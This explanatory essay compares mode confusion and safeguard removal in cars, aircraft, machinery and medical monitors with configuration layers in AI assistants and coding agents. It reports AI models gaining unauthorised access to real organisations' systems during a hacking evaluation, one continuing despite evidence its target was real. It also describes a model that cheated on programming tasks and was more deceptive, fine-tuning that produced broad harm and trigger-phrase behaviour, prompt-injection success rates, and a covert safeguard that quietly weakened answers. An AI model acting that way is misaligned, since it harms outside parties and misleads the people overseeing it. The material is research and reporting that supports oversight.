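Uber's system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

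Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, and the braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

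These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car had also approached at 45 miles per hour, and the NTSB gives 43 as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. The NTSB said only that the standard car "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. It concluded more firmly that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing what they could do.

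The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The Board also found that she understood how Uber's system worked, so the crash is less useful as evidence of mode confusion than of what happens when a deployer removes several safeguards that depend on one another. Uber's one-second delay made sense only if an alert person was ready to brake. Yet five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators to one in each test car, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

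Uber restarted its tests in December 2018 with two people in each car and Volvo's collision warning and braking switched on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency, which solved this part of the technical conflict.

### A warning that depended on an option

The Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An "AOA DISAGREE" alert was meant to warn pilots when the vanes gave different values. Airlines could also pay extra for an indicator that displayed the angle itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (2019). Boeing said in *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that it had intended the alert to be standard on every aircraft, but that the alert worked only on those with the indicator.

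Southwest Airlines, the largest customer for the MAX, believed it had the alert and told Reuters in November 2018 that it was installed, according to The Irish Times' *Boeing says 737 MAX alert was ‘not activated as intended’*. A Southwest spokesman later said that Boeing had told the airline that the alert depended on the indicator only after Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 (Claims Journal, 2019). The Federal Aviation Administration did not know before the crash either, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019). Boeing acknowledged in a statement, published in Runway Girl Network's *Boeing assures all MAX will have activated alert*, that its engineers had found the fault in 2017 and decided that it did not affect safety.

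Southwest lost the warning because it had declined an instrument that Boeing's software required for the alert to work, not because it had altered a setting. Normal operation could not reveal this, because the warning would be absent whether the vanes agreed or the alert could not work. The unlit indicator light at Three Mile Island was ambiguous in the same way.

It is less clear how much the missing alert contributed to the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Early investigation reports found that false angle-of-attack readings had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down. Boeing maintains that the alert was not a safety feature, because pilots' procedures rely on airspeed, attitude, altitude and a stall warning that shakes the control column. A safety review that Boeing convened in December 2018 reached the same conclusion. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee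 nevertheless listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. Without the alert, the crew could not report it to the mechanics, who therefore lacked a clue that would have helped them find the badly calibrated sensor. Boeing's argument concerns what pilots need to fly the aircraft and does not address maintenance. Boeing has since changed the software so that the alert works without the indicator.

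### Why people bypass machine guards

Switching off a safeguard is common in factories. Many machines have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens a guard door. Workers can defeat it by bridging the switch or leaving a spare key in it, so the machine runs with the door open.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a German statutory accident insurance survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2 percent of the machines in their companies, temporarily on 17.2 percent and permanently on 10 percent. DGUV considers the permanent cases especially dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know about them. Someone who bridges a switch for an hour to fix a jam knows that opening the door no longer stops the machine, but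 if the bridge stays in place, workers on the next shift can't tell that by looking at the closed door.

Respondents said that people defeat safeguards most often during troubleshooting (63.3 percent), set-up and adjustment (52.1 percent) and repair (51.1 percent). Workers doing these jobs usually have to watch the machine move. If the manufacturer has provided no safe mode for this, such as slow running with the door open, they improvise one. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives the same explanation and adds that the problem also affects newer machines on a large scale. Respondents least often saw people defeat light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less.

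Managers often know that safeguards have been defeated. Just over half of the respondents had come across a case where a superior knew. About one in five had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard, mostly during installation and testing, and in several companies the fitters had explained how to do it.

| | Managers tolerate it | Managers don't |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
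| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by a defeated safeguard | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have an immense influence. That is plausible, but the survey shows only a correlation. A company whose machines are awkward to use may have both more tolerant managers and more accidents. DGUV recruited volunteers at trade fairs and through social media, and they gave estimates without inspecting machines. The figure of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany also calls for caution, because EUROGIP's *handling of machine safety devices in question* (2022) reports it without explaining how it was derived.

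It is also uncertain whether the practice is declining. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) questioned about 1,000 experts and investigated about 200 machines. Their well-known figure of 37 percent is a share of machines according to DGUV, but a share of protective devices according to KANBrief. The newer estimate is lower, at 27.2 percent, and 57.3 percent of the later respondents believed that things had improved over ten years. But DGUV describes the older study as one of metalworking machines, and the newer estimate for the wood and metal industries is 39.6 percent.

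### Local changes that make a system safer

Manufacturers choose settings for thousands of workplaces they will never see, so some local changes are improvements. Local changes are unavoidable with CT scanners. The FDA considers it inappropriate to set one best dose for every brain scan, because the right dose depends on the scanner and on the patient's size, age and condition.

Hospitals can reduce unnecessary heart-monitor alarms by changing the manufacturer's settings. The monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate leaves a set range. If that range is too narrow, most alarms are for patients who need no help, and nurses learn to respond slowly or not at all. Whalen and colleagues (2014), in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, describe a general ward at Boston Medical Center where the manufacturer's defaults caused too many alarms, many of which stopped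 by themselves before anyone responded. The hospital set the limits at 45 and 130 beats a minute and made the heart-rate alarms continue until a nurse dealt with them. The weekly number of audible alarms fell by 89 percent.

The hospital found no adverse events from missed heart problems after the change, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest fell by half. These results are encouraging, but they come from a before-and-after comparison on one ward. Missed events are rare enough that a ward could have poor limits for months without recording one, and a small number of cardiac arrests can halve by chance. The hospital also changed two things at once, so the results do not show how much the wider limits contributed.

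Graham and Cvach (2010), in *Monitor Alarm Fatigue*, report a smaller reduction at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Critical alarms on one ward fell by 43 percent after staff changed the default limits and trained nurses to set limits for individual patients. A lower alarm count does not by itself show that patients are safer, since switching the monitors off would reduce it to zero. Hospitals that adjust limits therefore also need to look for events the old limits would have caught, for example by reviewing the monitors' stored recordings.

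A good change can still mislead people who have not heard of it. A nurse from a ward with an upper limit of 120 may take a quiet monitor to mean that the patient's heart rate is below 120, when with the Boston limits it could be 129.

### Keeping track of changes

Configuration control is the engineering term for how an organisation decides on changes, records them and checks their effects. Four common methods would have had very different effects in the three cases.

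| Method | Cedars-Sinai scanner | Uber's Volvo | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change log | Would show who altered the protocol and when | Would add little, because Uber knew what it had switched off | Would show nothing, because the airline made no change |
| Locked settings | Would have required someone with authority to make the change | Would not have helped, because Volvo had agreed to it | Would not have helped |
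| Comparison with a reference configuration | Would show the difference from the original protocol | Would show that emergency braking was off | Would show nothing if the reference was the aircraft as delivered |
| Retesting | A test scan with a dose meter would show the excess | A test with a dummy would show how the car responds | Feeding in two different angles would show that no alert appears |

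A change log takes little effort to keep and helps investigators, but it can prevent problems only if someone reads it. It also has to include the reason for each change, because otherwise a later engineer cannot tell whether restoring the factory value would correct a mistake or undo an improvement.

Locking a setting prevents casual and accidental changes. It also makes a wrong value harder to correct and can stop an operator from adapting the system, as when a nurse needs a different alarm limit for an athlete with a slow heartbeat. Hospitals can allow for such cases by locking only the ward's default limits and letting nurses change the limits for each patient.

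Comparing a system's settings with a reference works only if the reference is independent of that system. If a hospital saves its altered protocol as the new standard, every later scan will match it, and the comparison won't reveal the change. The FDA therefore recommended that each hospital also set an alert level for brain perfusion scans, and suggested 1 gray on the dose index that the scanner calculates. This level stays the same when someone edits the protocol. The FDA stressed that it was not a limit, since a doctor may have good reasons to exceed it.

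Of the four methods, only retesting would have revealed the problem in every case, because it checks what the system does and doesn't require a list of what has changed. It is also the most expensive, and it finds only faults the testers think to look for. Someone who believed the disagree alert was a standard feature would have had little reason to test it. The FDA combines several methods in its advice to hospitals. It recommends that any change to a default protocol go through the hospital's quality assurance programme, and that a radiologist and a physicist approve both the image quality and the dose.

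All four methods can work well even if the operator on shift learns nothing from them. The FDA also wants technologists to check the planned dose on the display before every scan and to know the range to expect. A scanner could make this easier by showing the planned dose beside the expected range. In the German survey, 72.4 percent of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards" as an effective remedy, more than any other measure. These include control systems that detect when someone has defeated a guard, which could also warn the next shift. As with marks on defaults, operators would not read the warnings if there were too many, so a deployer would do better to mark only changes that affect what the operator has to do or what the system will do in an emergency.

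### When a modifier takes on the manufacturer's duties

In the European Union, an organisation that changes a system far enough becomes legally responsible for it as if it had made it. The EU's AI Act calls the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market the provider. Most of a provider's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or safety equipment. European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, sets out three ways in which a deployer or anyone else can become the provider:

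- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- They make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or changes its intended purpose. If a hospital adjusts an alarm threshold within a range that the provider has assessed, it should remain a deployer. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become a provider, whether it adapted the chatbot through a system prompt or further training.

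The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must give its successor sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. Boeing's customers could have used such information about the disagree alert. However, a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one does not have to do any of this. A company that makes that change anyway takes on all the duties and may lack the documents it needs to fulfil them.

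The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, has a similar rule for machines. It covers changes by physical or digital means, so a software update can count. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires further protection. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's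 duties for the affected machine and must reassess its conformity. People who modify a machine for their own private use are exempt.

Under both laws, much depends on what the manufacturer foresaw. A change within the planned range leaves the manufacturer responsible for the design, even if it greatly affects the people nearby. A deployer who makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan for and that affects compliance with the AI Act can take on the manufacturer's duties, even if the change improves the system. The machinery rule fits a bridged interlock poorly, because bridging increases the risk but the obvious remedy is to remove the bridge, which requires no new protection. The employer's duty to remove it comes from workplace safety law.

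## Which configuration an AI assistant or agent is running in

Several organisations can change how an AI assistant behaves before anyone uses it. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the language model that produces the answers. A deployer, such as a bank, may build a help service on that model and give it standing instructions. The operator is the person who types the questions, whom AI companies call the "user". Some products are agents, which also run commands, edit files or send messages, so their users supervise them much as pilots supervise an autopilot.

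| Layer | Who can change it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer; the user, if there is a menu; an automatic switch | Usually a name in the menu |
| Developer's rules | The developer | Published descriptions, but not the exact filters |
| System prompt and tools | The deployer | Often nothing |
| User settings | The user or an administrator | A settings page |
| Permission mode | The user, an administrator or the software itself | A label on the screen |

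Different model names can refer to different configurations of the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards in Mythos 5, which it offers only to a small number of partners.

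OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, ranks OpenAI's instructions above the deployer's and the deployer's above the user's. A user can therefore get a refusal without seeing the instruction that caused it. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own chat apps, and xAI publishes those of its chatbot Grok. But a bank that builds on either company's model writes its own prompt and can keep it private.

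User settings and permission modes are easier to see, but other people can override them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an organisation's settings take precedence over the user's own.

### Automatic switching between models

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. It combined a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had not worked for part of the day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Both models answered under the name GPT-5, so a user who got a poor answer could not tell from the name whether the question was hard or the router was broken. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

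In September 2025 OpenAI began sending sensitive and emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Answering on request helps only users who already suspect a switch.

Several Claude models released in 2026 switch to a less capable model when automated checks flag a request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* list the topics that trigger a switch and the models that answer instead.

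| Flagged topic | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology that could also help make weapons | No switch | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Some work on building frontier language models | No switch | Opus 5 | An Opus model |

In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The model menu stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. The label and menu last longer than the ten-second highlight on an airliner's display, so a user who misses the notice can still check them. Someone who overlooks all three will keep asking the weaker model unrelated questions.

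A user who changes back may be switched again, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. The user may not have written that text, since the checks also cover files, search results, connected services and the assistant's memory. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a long security report could cause a switch without knowing which passage triggered it. Automatic switching is on by default. If a user turns it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

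When a deployer connects its own program to Claude without setting up a fallback, a flagged request returns a stop reason and the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as an answer. Anthropic offers deployers several ways to retry the request on another model, including building the retry themselves. Customers then depend on the deployer to tell them about the switch.

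Fallback also makes test scores harder to interpret, because one score can combine the work of two models. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists one setting of Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback". In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the safeguards kept rerouting the tasks to Opus 4.8.

OpenAI introduced a similar switch with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, but the notices came later. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, at first only the latest test version of one program showed users a notice when the system had rerouted their requests, and the other programs were to follow within days. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a different rule for deployers' programs, under which they would receive an error code.

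### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that gave users no notice. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, a paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that it would answer certain requests about building frontier language models less effectively, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explained that a user could therefore mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

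A pilot who misses a mode change will usually find out when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly. A weak answer to a hard problem is less noticeable because models often fail at hard problems. Users who had read the paragraph about the safeguard were hardly better off, because they knew it existed but not which answers it had affected.

Researchers and developers protested, and the next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for initially hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly and flag fewer harmless ones by mistake. Anthropic warned that users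 might see more false alarms with the visible safeguard. But users who see a false alarm can rephrase the request or use another model, whereas they may build on a weakened answer if they aren't told about it.

Anthropic also rewrote the passage in its documentation on 11 June and recorded this in the system card's list of changes. Willison (2026) had quoted the original wording a day earlier in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

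### Permission modes in coding agents

Claude Code can run on a programmer's own computer, where a wrong command may delete files or publish a password. Its permission mode determines what it can do without asking. Anthropic's current documentation describes six modes, and the status bar shows which is active.

| Status bar | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual mode on | Reads files in the project folder and runs commands that only read |
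| Accept edits on | Also creates, changes, moves and deletes files in that folder |
| Plan mode on | Explores the project and proposes changes |
| Auto mode on | Edits files in the folder, and takes other actions if a second model, the classifier, lets them through |
| Don't ask on | Takes only actions that need no approval or that the user has approved in advance, and refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions on | Almost anything |

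Some of these labels are easy to misread. "Accept edits" also covers deleting files. In "Don't ask" mode, the agent refuses whatever it would otherwise have asked about, although the label sounds like permission to go ahead. In the settings files, the value for manual mode is "default", although newer versions start ordinary sessions in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode.

The same key can also have different effects. In plan mode, Shift+Tab normally ends planning by moving to the next mode, but if a finished plan is awaiting approval, the key approves it and the agent starts editing. A user who presses it then to leave plan mode makes the kind of mode error that Norman found in text editors. The request for approval is on the screen, but a user who presses the key many times a day may do so before reading it.

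The status bar shows "Plan mode on" for two different behaviours, just as one vertical speed annunciation covered climbs with and without a limit. In most sessions, the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan. If the user has made bypass mode available in a terminal session, the agent is still instructed not to edit, but the software does not enforce this. To tell which behaviour applies, the user has to remember how the session started or press Shift+Tab to see whether bypass mode appears in the sequence.

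The agent can also start or stop asking for approval without a direct command. When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent asks for approval again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The pause is hard to miss because a question appears on the screen, but the return to auto mode is easier to overlook because the only change in the agent's behaviour is that it stops asking.

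The starting mode depends on the command that opens the session, on the user, project and organisation settings, and on the software version. Someone who has never chosen a mode may therefore find after an update that the agent no longer asks before most actions. Anthropic explains the new default in a terminal notice that appears once, at the top of the first affected session. A project's settings can also make plan mode the starting mode in the terminal, but Anthropic's VS Code extension ignores that setting, so the same project can open in two different modes on one computer.

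Users can also set limits by stating them in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent must not upload code to the shared repository, the classifier in auto mode will block uploads. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, and the software condenses long conversations to make room. If condensing removes the user's message, the limit can be lost while the user may still be relying on it. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule in the settings for anyone who needs a guarantee.

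### How people use these modes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code records from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

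Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users keep watching the agent. That may be right, but people who approve each action can object at every prompt and so have less need to interrupt, which would also produce this pattern. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Neither reason requires the user to know what the agent was allowed to do. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

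Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and later for its other customers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans. The approval rate is high partly because many commands are harmless. Anthropic also attributes it to what *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

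Many users had already removed most of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026 almost half of active terminal users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules covered a whole programming language, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. For these users, the status bar correctly showed manual mode, but the agent could run most programs without asking.

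To compare human approval with the classifier, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who were told only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89 percent of the time. Testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts rejected only about 5 percent. Programmers may be more careful with their own files than these testers, who had nothing to lose, but the gap is wide, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

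The permission mode also affects how well an agent resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Trajectory Labs tested this for Anthropic with 72 attacks, each repeated ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, carried out the attacker's instructions in 19 percent of attempts in "Full Access" mode and about 6 percent in "Auto-review" mode. Newer Claude models did so in 0.09 percent of attempts in bypass mode and never in auto mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so its current rate may differ.

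These studies measured what people approved and how often they interrupted, but none asked users which mode was active. A tester who approved a dangerous command may have known that the agent was in manual mode. Eom and Lee's method of pausing a drive to ask which mode is active would also suit coding agents. Researchers could also have users predict whether the agent would ask before deleting a file. This prediction matters more than naming the mode, because a user can read "accept edits on" correctly and still not expect the agent to delete files.

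### Changes to the prompt and the model

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt early that morning without authorisation, bypassing its review of such changes. The new text directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Users could not see the prompt, but they noticed the change because the replies were so off-topic. If the new text had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

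xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and monitor the replies around the clock. Publication lets outsiders compare versions, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Monitoring the replies does not depend on this, and it can also reveal a change that bypassed the review.

A deployer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the deployer chooses. This changes the model's weights, so there is no new text for anyone to read. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The new model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the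 time on questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o never did.

When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, the broader effect did not appear. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only if the request included a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers mainly when the phrase was present. It had in effect acquired a second mode with no indicator to show when it was active, and a deployer who tested it without the phrase would have seen little wrong.

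*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same broad effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and in up to 40 percent of answers. Researchers at OpenAI also reproduced it and found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

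These experiments used deliberately harmful training data, so they do not show that a bank would get a harmful model by fine-tuning on its own polite letters. There is some evidence of a milder risk, since Qi and colleagues (2023) found that even ordinary, harmless training data could make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. Deployers who fine-tune a model therefore need to test it on subjects that the training did not cover. Fine-tuning may also give them legal duties in the EU.

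### A test environment with internet access

The people in charge of an AI system can be wrong about its configuration even when they have written it down. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills on simulated computer networks, some of which its partner Irregular provides. The models were told in the prompt for these tests that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of the machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

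The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026. Neither company knew about the open connection until late July, when Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI made a similar disclosure.

The sentence in the prompt described the network as Anthropic intended it to be, and nothing linked it to the network's actual state. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness. An engineer could have tested the connection beforehand by trying to reach an outside address from inside the simulation. Anthropic lists careful checks of every route to the internet and live monitoring of the tests among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

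The models were a poor independent check because they had the same false information. For most of each run, they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but another continued despite such evidence. Anthropic cautions that these were three separate incidents, not a controlled comparison of models.

Other choices were safe only if the network was closed, just as Uber's one-second braking delay was safe only with an attentive driver. Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, to measure what the models could do without them. Its prompt also didn't limit where the models could search.

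## How a learned model's internal state differs from a mode

Every mode and setting described so far has a correct value that someone could look up or test. The autopilot on Manawanui was engaged, and some of Anthropic's simulated networks had internet access, whatever the people in charge believed. An AI assistant has settings like these, but its behaviour also depends on its language model's internal state. This state is the pattern of activations, the numbers the model calculates from its input text as it produces an answer.

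| | Designed mode | Internal state of a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A designer wrote its rules | Training shaped it |
| Possible values | A finite list | A continuous range, with no official list |
| True value | Stored in the system | Not stored under any name, so researchers have to infer it |
| Changes | When the condition in a rule is met | With every word the model reads or writes |
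| Display | Software sends the stored value to an indicator | Someone has to find a pattern, name it and choose a threshold |

HOLD is an autothrottle mode that Boeing's engineers defined. The software records which mode is active and can send that value to the pilots' display. A pilot may overlook or misunderstand the word "HOLD", but nobody has to infer the mode from the engines' behaviour.

A language model has no stored value that records its mode. It processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. The model spreads each concept, such as "this looks like a test" or "this user is upset", over many of these numbers and uses the same numbers for many concepts, so no single number stands for one concept. The number of states that researchers find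 therefore depends on the tool they use. One tool divides the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o into 2.1 million patterns, while another sorts a model's activations by the words in its vocabulary.

A pattern in a model's activations can also be present to any degree, whereas the 737's approach mode is either active or not. The activations may resemble those for a test situation only slightly, for example, so anyone designing a warning light for that pattern has to decide how strong the resemblance must be before the light comes on.

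The fine-tuned model with the trigger phrase had something like a second mode, so the contrast is not absolute. But the formal tests for mode confusion require a complete list of a system's states and transitions, and nobody has one for a language model.

### Knowing, representing and saying

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to delete old records from a test copy of a customer database, but the agent is connected to the live database. The connection is part of the agent's configuration, and the programmer is wrong about it just as a pilot can be wrong about a mode.

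The model may also represent its situation as a test or as real work, meaning that its activations carry this information in a form that can affect what it does. This implies nothing about whether the model is conscious. Finally, the model may write that it is working on a copy, write that it is working on the live database, or not mention which one it is working on.

A programmer's belief about whether a database is live and a model's representation of it can be right or wrong independently. A programmer who has checked the connection may still be surprised if the model treats the live database as an exercise and deletes records carelessly. A researcher can find out what the programmer believes by asking, as Eom and Lee asked drivers, but has to examine the model's activations to find out what it represents, because its messages may omit or misstate this.

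### Finding a direction and reading it

Researchers often look for a concept as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activations. As a simplified example, suppose an activation had only two numbers and someone wanted to detect flattery.

1. Run flattering answers and plain answers through the model, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average each set. Say the flattering answers average (4, 3) and the plain ones (1, −1).
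3. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference, (3, 4), is the direction for flattery, and its length is 5.
4. To read a new answer, multiply its activation by the direction number by number, add the results and divide by the length. An activation of (2, 1) gives (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.
5. Compare this reading with the two averages. By the same calculation, the average flattering answer scores 4.8 and the average plain one −0.2.
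6. Add the direction to the model's activations while it writes, and check whether its answers become more flattering. Researchers call this steering.

The new answer's score of 2 is almost halfway between the averages, so a simple "flattery" light would hide how uncertain the reading is. The last step is needed because the direction may have picked up something other than flattery. For example, it might partly measure length if the flattering answers were also longer.

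Chen and colleagues used this method to find persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, their procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait to extract its direction automatically, as the difference between two averages. Developers can use the direction to monitor the trait while the model runs, or subtract it from the activations to suppress the trait. But they can't use persona vectors to detect a trait that nobody has thought to describe.

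### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can compare all the patterns they can find in two versions of a model, without choosing a trait in advance. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), with versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions are called latents, and the researchers' dictionary had 2.1 million of them. They ran 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled harmful behaviour most strongly.

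The strongest was a latent that the researchers named "toxic persona", because the texts that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less harmful. The increase in this latent perfectly separated the harmful models from the others that Wang and colleagues examined, but this is less impressive because they had ranked the latents by their increase in nine of the harmful models.

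A second experiment is better evidence that such a reading could give early warning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples.

| Share of bad examples | "Toxic persona" latent | Harmful answers to the 44 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Substantially more active | None |
| 25% | Substantially more active | Some, after training on bad health advice |
| 75% | Substantially more active | Some, after training on either health advice or code |

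At 5 percent, a deployer who tested only the answers would have found nothing wrong. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model gave no harmful answers to the 44 questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

The researchers' task was easier because they knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for. When they ranked the latents without using the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent was still among the top 100, but somebody would have had to examine those candidates and recognise it as a danger. Nor can anyone tell from the latent's activity what a model will do in a particular conversation. Different training data made the models harmful in different ways, and no single latent matched any model's whole pattern of behaviour.

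### Reading activations as words

A list of words would be easier for an operator to understand than a numbered latent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) produce such a list with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which they built for Anthropic's Claude models.

1. Take an activation in a middle layer and calculate how a small change in each of its numbers would affect the final layer, at that token and all later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix.
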